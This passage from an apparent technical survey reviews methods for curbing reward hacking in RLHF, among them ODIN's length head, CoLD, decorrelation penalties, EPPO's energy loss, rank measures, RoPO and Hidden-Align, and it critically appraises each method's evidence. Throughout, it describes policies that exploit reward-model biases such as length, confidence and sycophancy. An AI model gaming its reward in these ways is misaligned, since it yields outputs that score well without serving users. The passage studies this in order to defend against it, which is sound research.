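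R2M's gain comes with a greater risk of reward hacking. Unlike IBL, R2M makes the reward depend on the policy's own activations, which training can shift without improving the answers. R2M also builds its new training pairs from the answers to each prompt that the reward model itself scores highest and lowest. If the reward model already prefers a hacked answer, the update strengthens that preference.

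## Decorrelation and orthogonality against length and other biases

InfoRM's bottleneck has no means of removing a preference for length that annotators consistently share. Removing a bias of this kind usually requires naming the feature that the reward should ignore. Decorrelation penalties can do that, but the name covers two different aims. One is to make the dimensions of a hidden state uncorrelated with one another, so that they carry less redundant information. The other is to make a reward uncorrelated with a single nuisance, usually length. Success at the first does little for the second. If one dimension encodes length and is uncorrelated with all the others, a penalty on correlations between dimensions is zero, and the reward head can still read length from it. (Orthogonality has other uses too, such as keeping safety training from disturbing capabilities, which a later section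 covers.)

### Decorrelating every dimension

The standard penalty on correlated dimensions comes from image pretraining. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, train a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. Take a batch of $n$ vectors in $d$ dimensions, and let $u_{ij}$ be the amount by which entry $j$ of vector $i$ exceeds that entry's batch average. The covariance of dimensions $j$ and $k$, and the penalty on all such covariances, are

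$$C_{jk}=\frac{u_{1j}u_{1k}+\dots+u_{nj}u_{nk}}{n-1},\qquad \text{penalty}=\frac1d\sum_{j\neq k}C_{jk}^2.$$

The covariance penalty discourages different dimensions from encoding the same thing. It also equals zero when all the vectors are identical, so VICReg adds a variance term that penalizes any dimension whose standard deviation falls below 1. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, trained a network with the covariance penalty but without the variance term. A linear classifier on its features reached 18.8% accuracy on a ten-class image dataset, compared with 89.6% with both terms. Preference training would resist total collapse, since identical hidden states cannot separate good answers from bad ones, but the variance of individual dimensions could still shrink to zero.

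There appears to be no clear published test of this penalty on a policy's hidden states during RLHF or DPO. The nearest is DecPO, from Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* They add $\|zz^\top-I\|_F^2$ (the sum of the squared entries of $zz^\top-I$) to the DPO loss with a weight of 0.0001, where $z$ holds normalized activations from inside one of the model's feed-forward blocks. It is unclear whether the product compares dimensions or inputs. Yan and colleagues call it a feature correlation matrix, but elsewhere they measure decorrelation by comparing activations from different inputs. The difference matters less than one might expect, because for any $n\times d$ matrix $Z$,

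$$\|ZZ^\top-I_n\|_F^2-\|Z^\top Z-I_d\|_F^2=n-d.$$

The right-hand side is constant, so both penalties have the same gradient. They differ in normalization, which rescales either each input's vector or each dimension. Unlike a covariance, the stated formula also does not subtract the batch mean.

DecPO scored higher than DPO in all nine combinations of three Llama models and three datasets, with GPT-3.5 as judge. On the toxicity dataset, the share of acceptable answers rose from 44% with DPO to 56% with DecPO for the Llama 2 base model, from 30% to 43% for its chat version, and from 56% to 57% for Llama 3. The toxicity scores are all whole percentages, which is consistent with a test set of 100 prompts. With that many prompts, a 12-point gap would have a standard error of about 7 points. The results also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between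 datasets. If Yan and colleagues chose layers by these scores, the reported gains overstate the improvement.

The DecPO experiments did not test reward hacking. The DecPO paper treats the method's larger reward margins as a benefit, but it also argues that DPO overfits because it drives the margin between chosen and rejected answers too high. DecPO's larger margins are therefore ambiguous evidence.

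### ODIN gives length its own head

To reduce length bias, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter one. Noise was added to the small model's input so that it would learn little beyond crude features such as length, and only the large model was used for PPO. The method relies on the small model learning length without explicit supervision.

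Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, use one network and put length into the loss. Two linear heads read the same hidden state $h$ and return a quality reward $r^Q=W_Qh$ and a length reward $r^L=W_Lh$. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

- The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to $r^Q+r^L$. The two heads together have to explain the annotators' choices, so the length head can absorb a preference for long answers.
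- The length loss is $|\rho(r^Q,L)|-\rho(r^L,L)$, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ the Pearson correlation across a batch. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality reward is uncorrelated with length and the length reward is perfectly correlated with it.
- The orthogonality loss is $|W_QW_L^\top|$, which is zero when the two heads read perpendicular directions.

Chen and colleagues normalize the weights of both heads because setting $W_Q$ to zero would otherwise minimize the quality head's share of the last two terms without the head learning anything. They discard the length head before reinforcement learning and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

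Orthogonal heads do not guarantee uncorrelated rewards. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state, the covariance of the two rewards is $W_Q\Sigma W_L^\top$. Take $W_Q=(1,0)$ and $W_L=(0,1)$, with two features of variance 1 that correlate at 0.8. The heads are perpendicular, but the rewards also correlate at 0.8. Orthogonality would suffice if the hidden dimensions were uncorrelated and equally variable, which is what VICReg's covariance and variance terms encourage. ODIN has no such terms, so the length loss should do most of the work, and the ablation agrees:

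| Reward model | Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.42 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Length loss only | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Length and orthogonality losses | 0.01 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Annotators chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The accuracies in the last two columns imply that the standard model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and the full ODIN model in about 73%. ODIN still favoured the longer answer more often than the annotators did, although its overall correlation with length was almost zero. This is probably because the length loss computes correlations across different prompts, separately for chosen and rejected answers, and never compares the two answers to the same prompt.

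### ODIN's policies at matched length

Chen and colleagues trained many policies from the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna, using PPO and a simpler policy-gradient method called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 300 prompts with Vicuna's own, and the researchers compared the best score each method reached at each average length. With both algorithms, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with the standard reward model at every length from 210 tokens up. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens. The baselines could also use reward clipping and a length penalty, and they had a larger compute budget, which probably favoured them in a comparison of best scores. A stronger output KL penalty also kept answers short, but it moved the scores back towards Vicuna's.

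Eight college students then compared answers from ODIN's policies with answers from policies trained on a standard reward model plus a length penalty. The two policies in each comparison gave answers of similar average length, near 220, 238 or 265 tokens. The students preferred ODIN's answers in all three comparisons, more clearly at the greater lengths. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, ODIN's policies scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher than the standard ones at matched length. On three other benchmarks, the differences were under 0.7 points, some favoring ODIN and others the standard policies.

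Because the lengths were matched, neither GPT-4 nor the students could reward a policy simply for writing more, so this is stronger evidence than a raw win rate. It supports the claim that ODIN reduces one known form of reward hacking.

### CoLD applies the idea to reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found that such models gave higher scores to steps that another model had padded out without changing their content. Their remedy trains the reward model $r$ jointly with a small bias estimator $b$. If $\rho_r$ and $\rho_b$ are the correlations of the two outputs with step length, the added loss is

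$$\lambda_r\rho_r^2-\lambda_b\rho_b^2.$$

The first term pushes the reward's correlation with length towards zero, and the second strengthens the estimator's correlation with length. A separate loss trains the product $r\,\sigma(b)$ to predict whether a step is correct. When scoring solutions, CoLD subtracts a multiple of $\sigma(b)$ and a penalty proportional to length from this product.

Zheng and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On the competition problems of MATH500, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2% and average solution length fell from 556 tokens to 313. With solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 37.2%. CoLD also improved accuracy and shortened answers when it supplied the reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO.

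The ablation provides little evidence about the correlation penalty itself, because the difference in accuracy was small and joint training changes more than the correlations. Without joint training, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% on MATH500, a difference of six problems out of 500. Most of the shortening came from the explicit length penalty. With that penalty removed and joint training kept, average length went back up to 495 tokens.

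### What a zero correlation can hide

ODIN and CoLD both penalize linear correlation, which can be zero even when length fully determines the reward. Suppose an answer's length deviates from the average by $L=-1$, 0 or 1, equally often, and the reward is $L^2$. The averages of $L$ and $L\cdot L^2=L^3$ are both zero, so the covariance is zero, and so is the rank correlation. Yet a policy can earn the maximum reward by writing answers that are shorter or longer than average.

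The correlation also depends on which answers it is computed over. If the policy learns to avoid short answers, only $L=0$ and $L=1$ remain, where the same reward has a correlation of exactly 1 with length. A penalty computed on preference data would have been zero.

One response is to demand statistical independence, which rules out curved relationships as well as linear ones. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, train an encoder that splits each text into bias-free variables $Z_C$ and spurious variables $Z_S$, and a decoder that reconstructs the text from both. An extra penalty, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures any dependence between $Z_C$ and a named nuisance $S$. The reward model then receives only $Z_C$. (Sparse-feature reward models, covered in a later section, also score answers from separated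 factors.)

### Guarantees and their assumptions

Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure recovers the bias-free variables up to an invertible transformation, so that nothing relevant is lost and nothing spurious gets in. The guarantee for a known nuisance requires three things:

- An invertible function generates the text from the hidden variables, so the text determines all of them.
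- The bias-free variables are independent of $S$.
- A change in $S$ alters the probability of every event that involves the spurious variables. Two different values of $S$ can be enough.

Independence is the most restrictive of these for length. If careful answers tend to be longer, carefulness is not independent of length, so the method treats carefulness as spurious and discards it.

A second theorem covers the case where the spurious variables are unknown. It assumes several annotators, each of whose rewards is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and shows that what these rewards have in common can be recovered. This shared part is free of bias only if every annotator's reward depends on all the legitimate variables and no spurious variable influences every annotator. A preference for length that all the annotators share would therefore be mistaken for a legitimate one.

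Ng and colleagues tested only the known-nuisance version, on small models. In one experiment, they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred answers and then weakened the pattern in the test data. The debiased reward model's worst accuracy was 63%, against 47% for a standard one. In another, the words in shoe reviews were correlated with the label, and the worst accuracy was 60% for the debiased model and 31% for the standard one. However, a reward model that received both $Z_C$ and $Z_S$ reached 55% there, so most of the gain came from the new encoding rather than from discarding the spurious part. Discarding it did cut a separate measure of bias from 0.42 to 0.15. Ng and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether the method resists optimization.

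### Reward bias substitution

All these methods target one bias at a time. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ask whether suppressing one bias shifts optimization pressure to another. They start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

For example, suppose that a reward adds one point per unit of length and one per unit of expressed confidence, that $\beta=1$, and that both features are normally distributed with variance 1 under the reference model. Optimization shifts the features' averages by $\Sigma g/\beta$, where $g$ is the vector of their reward weights and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose also that the features correlate at −0.5, so shorter answers tend to sound more confident. With the original reward, length and confidence each rise by $1-0.5=0.5$. Removing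 length from the reward leaves $g=(0,1)$. Confidence then rises by 1 instead of 0.5, and length falls by 0.5 although the reward no longer depends on it. If the features were uncorrelated, removing length would leave the shift in confidence unchanged, and with a correlation of +0.5 it would reduce that shift from 1.5 to 1.

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the optimized policy:

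| True reward | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably tell successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. As in the example, the proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and varies only the reference model. All test-set measurements are then identical, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer, but the four policies fall in different cells of the table. They also prove that measurements on the optimized policies are enough. This second result nearly restates the definitions, and it requires knowing the true reward and listing the biases to track.

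### What the substitution experiments found

In the main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from the reward. They ran four seeds for each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
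| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

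The 15-point loss of accuracy is large, but the experiment does not show that redirected pressure caused it. Shorter answers may leave less room for recalling facts and expressing doubt, in which case the result fits overcorrection as well as substitution. The penalty also had a fixed size, unrelated to any measured bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent reward models already penalize wordy correct answers, after training on data curated to remove the opposite bias. The paper tested the Skywork family, and the GRPO experiment used a reward model from that family, so the penalty may have had little length bias to remove.

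A re-test of an earlier correction gives firmer evidence that test-set scores can mislead. The correction fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was negative after the correction for the four strongest reward models, and for three of them it was larger in magnitude than before. When the corrected models selected answers to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one of them. ODIN's accuracy figures show a similar mismatch between pooled correlations and choices within a prompt.

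Other biases are tied to length. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. Favouring short answers could therefore increase flattery, though the GRPO experiment did not find this effect.

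None of the 30 published corrections that they surveyed reports enough to establish a successful mitigation. Five show true reward falling in at least one setting. Another twelve show it rising for the optimized policy but do not report what happened to a stated list of other biases, and the remaining thirteen do not measure true reward on the policy at all. Lamparth and colleagues recommend four practices:

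- Optimize against the corrected reward model, with best-of-n sampling or a short PPO or GRPO run, and evaluate the answers that result.
- Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, whichever of them the correction targets.
- Report the scale of the reward before and after. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, but it leaves accuracy on preference pairs unchanged.
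- Repeat the test with at least two reference models of different lineages.

These checks cover only the biases on the list. A policy could still exploit one that nobody measured.

### The case for single-bias corrections

The impossibility theorem shows that a fixed test set can miss substitution, not that substitution usually occurs. The end-to-end demonstration uses one policy, one reward model and a crude penalty on token count. Contaminated success still improves true reward, and leaving a known bias alone has its own drawbacks. ODIN's policies did better at matched length, although Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the policies became more confident or sycophantic.

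Fein and colleagues provide the best evidence for correcting biases one at a time. They average the reward model's final hidden states separately over examples with and without a trait, take the normalized difference as the trait's direction, and remove the hidden state's component along it. This reduced biases involving length, expressed uncertainty and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not correct sycophancy or preferences for particular models' writing styles. When Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested the correction, it raised true reward under best-of-n selection for four of five reward models.

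The method also works on the bias that the length penalty made worse. All five reward models preferred confident wrong answers to hedged ones, and adding a hedge to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After Fein and colleagues removed the uncertainty direction, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they had judged correctly and hedged answers on those they had misjudged. The same edit can remove several directions if they are first made perpendicular. Correcting only one of two linked biases may lead a policy to substitute the other. Training a policy after removing both length and uncertainty would test whether correcting them together prevents this.

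## Penalties on the norm, rank and spectrum of activations

Removing a direction for length or uncertainty requires knowing in advance which bias to target. Penalties on general properties of the activations, such as the size of the hidden states or the number of dimensions they use, don't require this knowledge. But these properties have no obvious link to the quality of an answer, so their connection with reward hacking needs evidence.

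### EPPO and energy loss

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measure the size of a hidden state by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A layer's energy loss is the norm of the state that enters it minus the norm of the state that leaves it,

$$\Delta E=\|h^{\text{in}}\|_1-\|h^{\text{out}}\|_1,$$

averaged over the tokens of an answer. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO, on dialogue and on summarization. The final layer's energy loss rose gradually in every case, mostly because the outgoing states shrank. In dialogue, the answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had larger energy losses than the same policy's normal answers. Earlier layers behaved less consistently.

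Their method, EPPO (energy loss-aware PPO), subtracts the change in energy loss from the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{SFT}}(x)-\Delta E_{\text{policy}}(x)\big|.$$

The supervised model's energy loss on each prompt is calculated once, before reinforcement learning starts. Suppose the vector (3, −4, 2) enters the final layer and (2, −1, 1) leaves it. Their L1 norms are 9 and 4, so the energy loss is 5. If the supervised model's energy loss on that prompt was 3 and η = 0.5, the deduction is 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1.

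EPPO restricts a single number per answer, whereas a squared-distance penalty such as LDIFS restricts every dimension of the hidden state. The policy can therefore change a lot under EPPO without losing reward. Miao and colleagues consider this freedom EPPO's main advantage over an output KL penalty.

### The theorem on contextual relevance

The theoretical argument for EPPO concerns $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information between prompt and answer. It is low when a model gives much the same answer to every prompt. The theorem states that

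$$I(X;Y)\le\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E+\alpha)^2\big]+\log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2},\qquad \alpha=\mathbb{E}\|H^{\text{out}}\|_1-\mathbb{E}\|H^{\text{in}}\|_1.$$

The proof treats each layer as a deterministic function and approximates the distribution of its output by a Gaussian in the output's norm, with standard deviation σ. Miao and colleagues conclude that when the energy loss is below $-\alpha$, increasing it lowers the upper bound on relevance. Above $-\alpha$, increasing it raises the bound, and they leave this case open.

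However, $-\alpha$ is the average energy loss, so the expectation in the theorem is the variance of the energy loss. Losses of 3, 5 and 7 have the same variance as losses of 13, 15 and 17, so a uniform rise during training would not change the upper bound. The proof must also contain an error. It allows any positive σ, but if every prompt has the same energy loss, the first term is zero, and σ = 0.1 gives an upper bound of about −1.4 on a quantity that cannot be negative. One doubtful step assumes that a probability density never exceeds 1, although the density of a deterministic layer's output is infinitely concentrated.

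A corollary applies the same bound to the entropy of the answers. Miao and colleagues use it to interpret EPPO as a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. The derivation assumes that the prompt fully determines the answer, but PPO samples its answers at random. The assumption also rules out any randomness that remains once the prompt is known, which is what entropy-regularized methods reward. The interpretation is therefore at most a loose analogy.

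Miao and colleagues' direct measurements are more useful. For three models, they calculated how much easier an answer is to predict when the prompt is present, which shows how much the answer depends on the prompt. Answers with very high energy losses depended less on it.

### EPPO's judged results

The table gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won, tied and lost on Llama3-8B, with GPT-4 as judge. InfoRM, the reward model with an information bottleneck, used ordinary PPO here, and EPPO used a standard reward model.

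| Prompts | Against PPO with output KL | Against PPO with length penalty | Against InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 59 / 30 / 11 | 69 / 22 / 9 | 40 / 39 / 21 |
| Harmlessness | 46 / 33 / 21 | 52 / 30 / 18 | 48 / 32 / 20 |
| AlpacaFarm | 51 / 29 / 20 | 58 / 26 / 16 | 39 / 36 / 25 |
| Summarization | 57 / 25 / 18 | 46 / 32 / 22 | 38 / 37 / 25 |

Combining EPPO with InfoRM increased EPPO's lead over InfoRM alone, for example to 60 / 25 / 15 on harmlessness prompts. EPPO's advantage over the KL penalty was smaller on Mistral-7B, where it won on 36% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 34%.

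A badly tuned KL baseline is unlikely to explain EPPO's advantage. Miao and colleagues tried five KL coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.5, and EPPO beat all of them on both AlpacaFarm and summarization. The closest result on AlpacaFarm was 51% to 20%, at a coefficient of 0.01. They also tuned η over eight values.

In the dialogue experiments, GPT-4 both labelled hacked answers and judged which method's answers were better. To check the judgments, Miao and colleagues repeated some comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two human experts who did not know which method had produced each answer. Claude also preferred EPPO to the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, by 50% to 23%, as did the humans, by 49% to 19%.

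The humans also agreed with GPT-4's hack labels on 97.5% of 200 dialogue answers. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were in the sample. If 5% of the answers were hacks, a labeller that never flagged anything would agree with the humans 95% of the time. Both GPT-4 and the humans looked only for the conspicuous failures that the InfoRM experiments counted as hacks. GPT-4 could not label hacks reliably in summaries, so the experiments used outliers in InfoRM's code as the labels there.

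The experiments had no gold reward, so the evidence on over-optimization is the win rate against the supervised model during training, as judged by GPT-4. With plain PPO, the win rate fell late in training. The KL penalty prevented most of that decline but also limited the improvement, while EPPO reached a higher win rate and kept it.

### Does energy loss cause hacking?

Energy loss and hacking rise together under PPO, and EPPO reduces both, but this does not show that energy loss causes hacking. The same would happen if energy loss were only a symptom, because keeping any sensitive measurement near its supervised value limits how far the policy can change. EPPO's advantage over the KL penalty suggests only that it restrains the policy better. Applying the same penalty to an earlier layer's norm, or to an arbitrary statistic of the final layer, would help test whether energy loss itself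 matters. Penalizing only increases in energy loss would also help, since EPPO penalizes decreases just as heavily.

In Llama-style models, a normalization step after the last transformer layer removes the overall scale of that layer's output. Multiplying the output by 1.1 therefore changes the energy loss but leaves every token probability the same. A change in the norm alone cannot make an answer worse, though it may accompany other changes that do.

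The same fact means that a policy could in principle restore its energy loss by rescaling its states while still writing hacked answers. The experiments show no sign of this, and a reward deduction provides no direct gradient towards it, but longer training would be a better test.

### Effective rank

Norms do not describe how hidden states are spread over their dimensions. To measure this, stack many hidden states as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values $s_1,\dots,s_d$, which give the amount of variation along perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives $p_i$, and the effective rank is

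$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four equal values of 0.25 give an effective rank of 4. The values (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. Doubling every hidden state changes neither result, so effective rank, unlike EPPO's penalty, does not depend on their overall size.

Studies use several versions of this measure. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes it from variances, which are proportional to the squared singular values. This lowers the value in the second example from 1.2 to about 1.003. Stable rank divides the total variance by the variance along the strongest direction. Another version counts the directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. Figures from different papers are therefore not comparable,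 though the measures often rise and fall together.

### Representation collapse in PPO

Concern about rank in policy training comes from experiments on small networks that play games and control simulated robots. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. During training, the activations feeding the last hidden layer grew, and the rank of that layer's output declined in five of the six games and seven of eight MuJoCo configurations. Performance eventually collapsed in three games and three MuJoCo tasks. Taking more gradient steps on each batch of experience made the collapse happen earlier.

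After a collapse, most neurons in the layer output zero for every input. The policy then chooses its actions with the same probabilities whatever is on the screen, and it can no longer recover through further training.

PPO's clipping is meant to prevent such drastic changes, but it limits them separately at each state. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single working neuron, with output 1 for state $x$ and 2 for state $y$. An update that widens the gap between two actions' logits by 0.1 at $x$ also widens it by 0.2 at $y$. Once the probability at $y$ reaches its limit, clipping switches off the gradient from $y$, but updates from $x$ keep pushing the probability further. With many working neurons, different states have less similar features, so an update from one state changes the policy less at others.

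Moalla and colleagues therefore proposed Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which adds a penalty on the features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PFO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big\|\phi_\theta(S_t)-\phi_{\text{old}}(S_t)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi(S_t)$ is the input to the last hidden layer's activation function in state $S_t$, and "old" means the policy that collected the current batch. The formula resembles LDIFS, but the reference changes with every batch. PFO therefore limits the speed of change but not the total distance from the starting model.

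With PFO, rank was higher, fewer neurons were inactive and action probabilities overshot their limits less. Performance no longer collapsed on the two Atari games that Moalla and colleagues examined most closely for this. The result is more convincing because they tuned the penalty's strength only to the nearest order of magnitude. But the networks were small, had no normalization layers and were not transformers.

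### What has happened since in language models

No published work appears to test PFO in RLHF, but the interference between inputs has a counterpart in language models. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) analyses how training on one example affects a model's output on others, and concludes that reinforcement learning can raise the model's confidence because its feature representations are highly similar. This parallel is theoretical and does not establish that language models collapse as the Atari agents did.

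Li and colleagues measured less dramatic changes in rank. They followed the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3.1 through its training stages, using the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each text. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than the DPO model with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made good answers more reliable and reduced variety without causing a collapse.

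### Is a high rank good or bad?

A high rank may reflect capacity. In Li and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the ten strongest directions of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model cut its accuracy on science questions from 84% to 23%, while deleting only those ten left accuracy at 85%. The weaker directions evidently carry information the model needs, so a penalty that suppressed them could seriously harm it.

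*SR-GRPO* (Tang and Yang, 2025) uses stable rank as the reward for reinforcement learning, with no human labels or learned reward model. Choosing the answer with the higher stable rank gave 84.0% accuracy on RewardBench. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on this reward improved its results by 10% in science and technical subjects and by 19% in mathematics. These benchmark gains do not show whether a policy can learn to inflate its stable rank without writing better answers.

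A low rank can instead be read as a sign of less noise. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that updates its hidden states repeatedly before writing an answer. On school mathematics and Python problems, the hidden states that led to correct answers had a consistently lower effective rank than those that led to wrong ones. But they had higher entropy, which Du and colleagues interpret as richer information. Effective rank is normally the exponential of an entropy, so these opposite results probably come from differences in how the two measures process the hidden states.

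Part of the disagreement arises because the studies build their matrices from different vectors. Li and colleagues take one vector from each of many texts, so their rank reflects how differently the model represents different inputs. The other two studies assess individual answers. A model could represent different prompts very differently while keeping its states within each answer compact. Tang and Yang's results are harder to reconcile with those of Du and colleagues, although the two studies used very different models and different definitions of rank.

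Neither very high nor very low rank is likely to be best. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry*, higher rank after SFT and DPO was associated with a better fit to the training data but less robustness to unfamiliar data, though the evidence is mainly correlational. *The Devil is in the Spectrum* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for the matrix that mixes information between tokens. A matrix that leaves every token unchanged has the highest possible rank but passes no information between tokens.

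### Rotating weights to keep neurons apart

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, blame over-optimization in DPO on crowding among the weights. They treat each column $w_i$ of a weight matrix as a neuron, scale it to length 1 and compute the matrix's hyperspherical energy,

$$\text{HE}(W)=\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\|\hat w_i-\hat w_j\|}.$$

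Two neurons at right angles contribute 0.71 to the energy for each ordering of the pair. At an angle of 5 degrees they contribute about 11.5, so a high energy indicates neurons that nearly duplicate one another. In the first two layers, SFT lowered the energy and DPO raised it. The rise was larger with a smaller $\beta$, the DPO parameter that restrains changes in the output.

The remedy, RoPO, lets training rotate all the neurons of a matrix together and change their lengths. Rotation preserves the angles between neurons, so the energy stays exactly constant. RoPO applies this constraint only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers and trains 0.015% of the parameters.

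RoPO constrains the weights and computes nothing from the hidden states. It can still be interpreted in terms of activations, since rotating every neuron by a matrix $R$ gives the same output as rotating the incoming hidden state by the inverse of $R$. Training can change which parts of the state each neuron responds to, but not how similar the neurons are to each other.

RoPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were 0.9 to 2.1 points above DPO's on three models. At these low win rates, a paired difference must be about 2.2 points to be significant, even ignoring variation between training runs. RoPO's lead of 1.9 to 4.0 points over the best baseline on MT-Bench is no more reliable, because that benchmark has only 80 questions.

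The evidence on forgetting is mixed. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight commonsense tests, where it averaged 85.0%, and then trained it for chat. Its average fell to 83.8% after DPO but was 85.4% after RoPO. DPO with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights and does not preserve angles, also kept the average at 85.0%, so training few parameters may be enough to prevent forgetting here. RoPO did learn the chat task better than LoRA, scoring 13.7 on AlpacaEval against 9.4.

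A closer comparison used DoRA, which, like RoPO, separates each neuron's length from its direction but lets the angles change. On Llama-3-8B, DoRA scored 11.2 on AlpacaEval, 2.5 points below RoPO. This gives some support to preserving angles but does not establish that crowded neurons cause reward hacking. The experiments measured hacking only indirectly, through long or repetitive answers and forgetting.

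### Hidden-Align draws correct answers together

RoPO keeps neurons apart, whereas Hidden-Align makes certain hidden states more alike. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, add it to DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model writes ten solutions (rollouts) to each problem. For each correct one, the method takes the final-layer hidden state just before the model starts writing its boxed answer. The added loss is

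$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos}=1-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(h_i,h_j),$$

where $P$ contains all pairs of correct solutions to the same problem. These states already have an average cosine similarity of about 0.84. The idea is that bringing them still closer removes traces of the particular route taken and strengthens what the correct solutions share.

With this loss weighted at 0.001, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose by 3.8 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 6.2 for the 4-billion model and 5.4 for the 14-billion model. Wang and colleagues ran their ablations on the 4-billion model, so the gains at the other two sizes are a useful check on the chosen settings. When they applied the same loss to the logits instead of the hidden states, accuracy barely improved, but they tried only one weight.

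The ablations cast doubt on the explanation. The table gives average accuracy on four competition benchmarks:

| Loss added to DAPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Draw correct solutions together | 49.7% |
| Push all solutions apart | 45.3% |
| Push incorrect solutions apart | 44.4% |
| Draw all solutions together | 42.6% |
| Push correct and incorrect solutions apart | 41.2% |
| Draw correct solutions together and push all apart | 39.9% |

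A loss that pushes all solutions apart, nearly the opposite of Hidden-Align, also beat the baseline by 3.5 points, yet combining the two losses did worse than using neither. The result was very sensitive to the weight. Halving it to 0.0005 cut accuracy to 43.8%, while 0.005 gave 40.4% and 0.01 made training diverge. This irregular pattern suggests that differences of a few points may be noise between training runs. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint. Accuracy peaked after about 160 to 200 steps and then declined, both with and without Hidden-Align.

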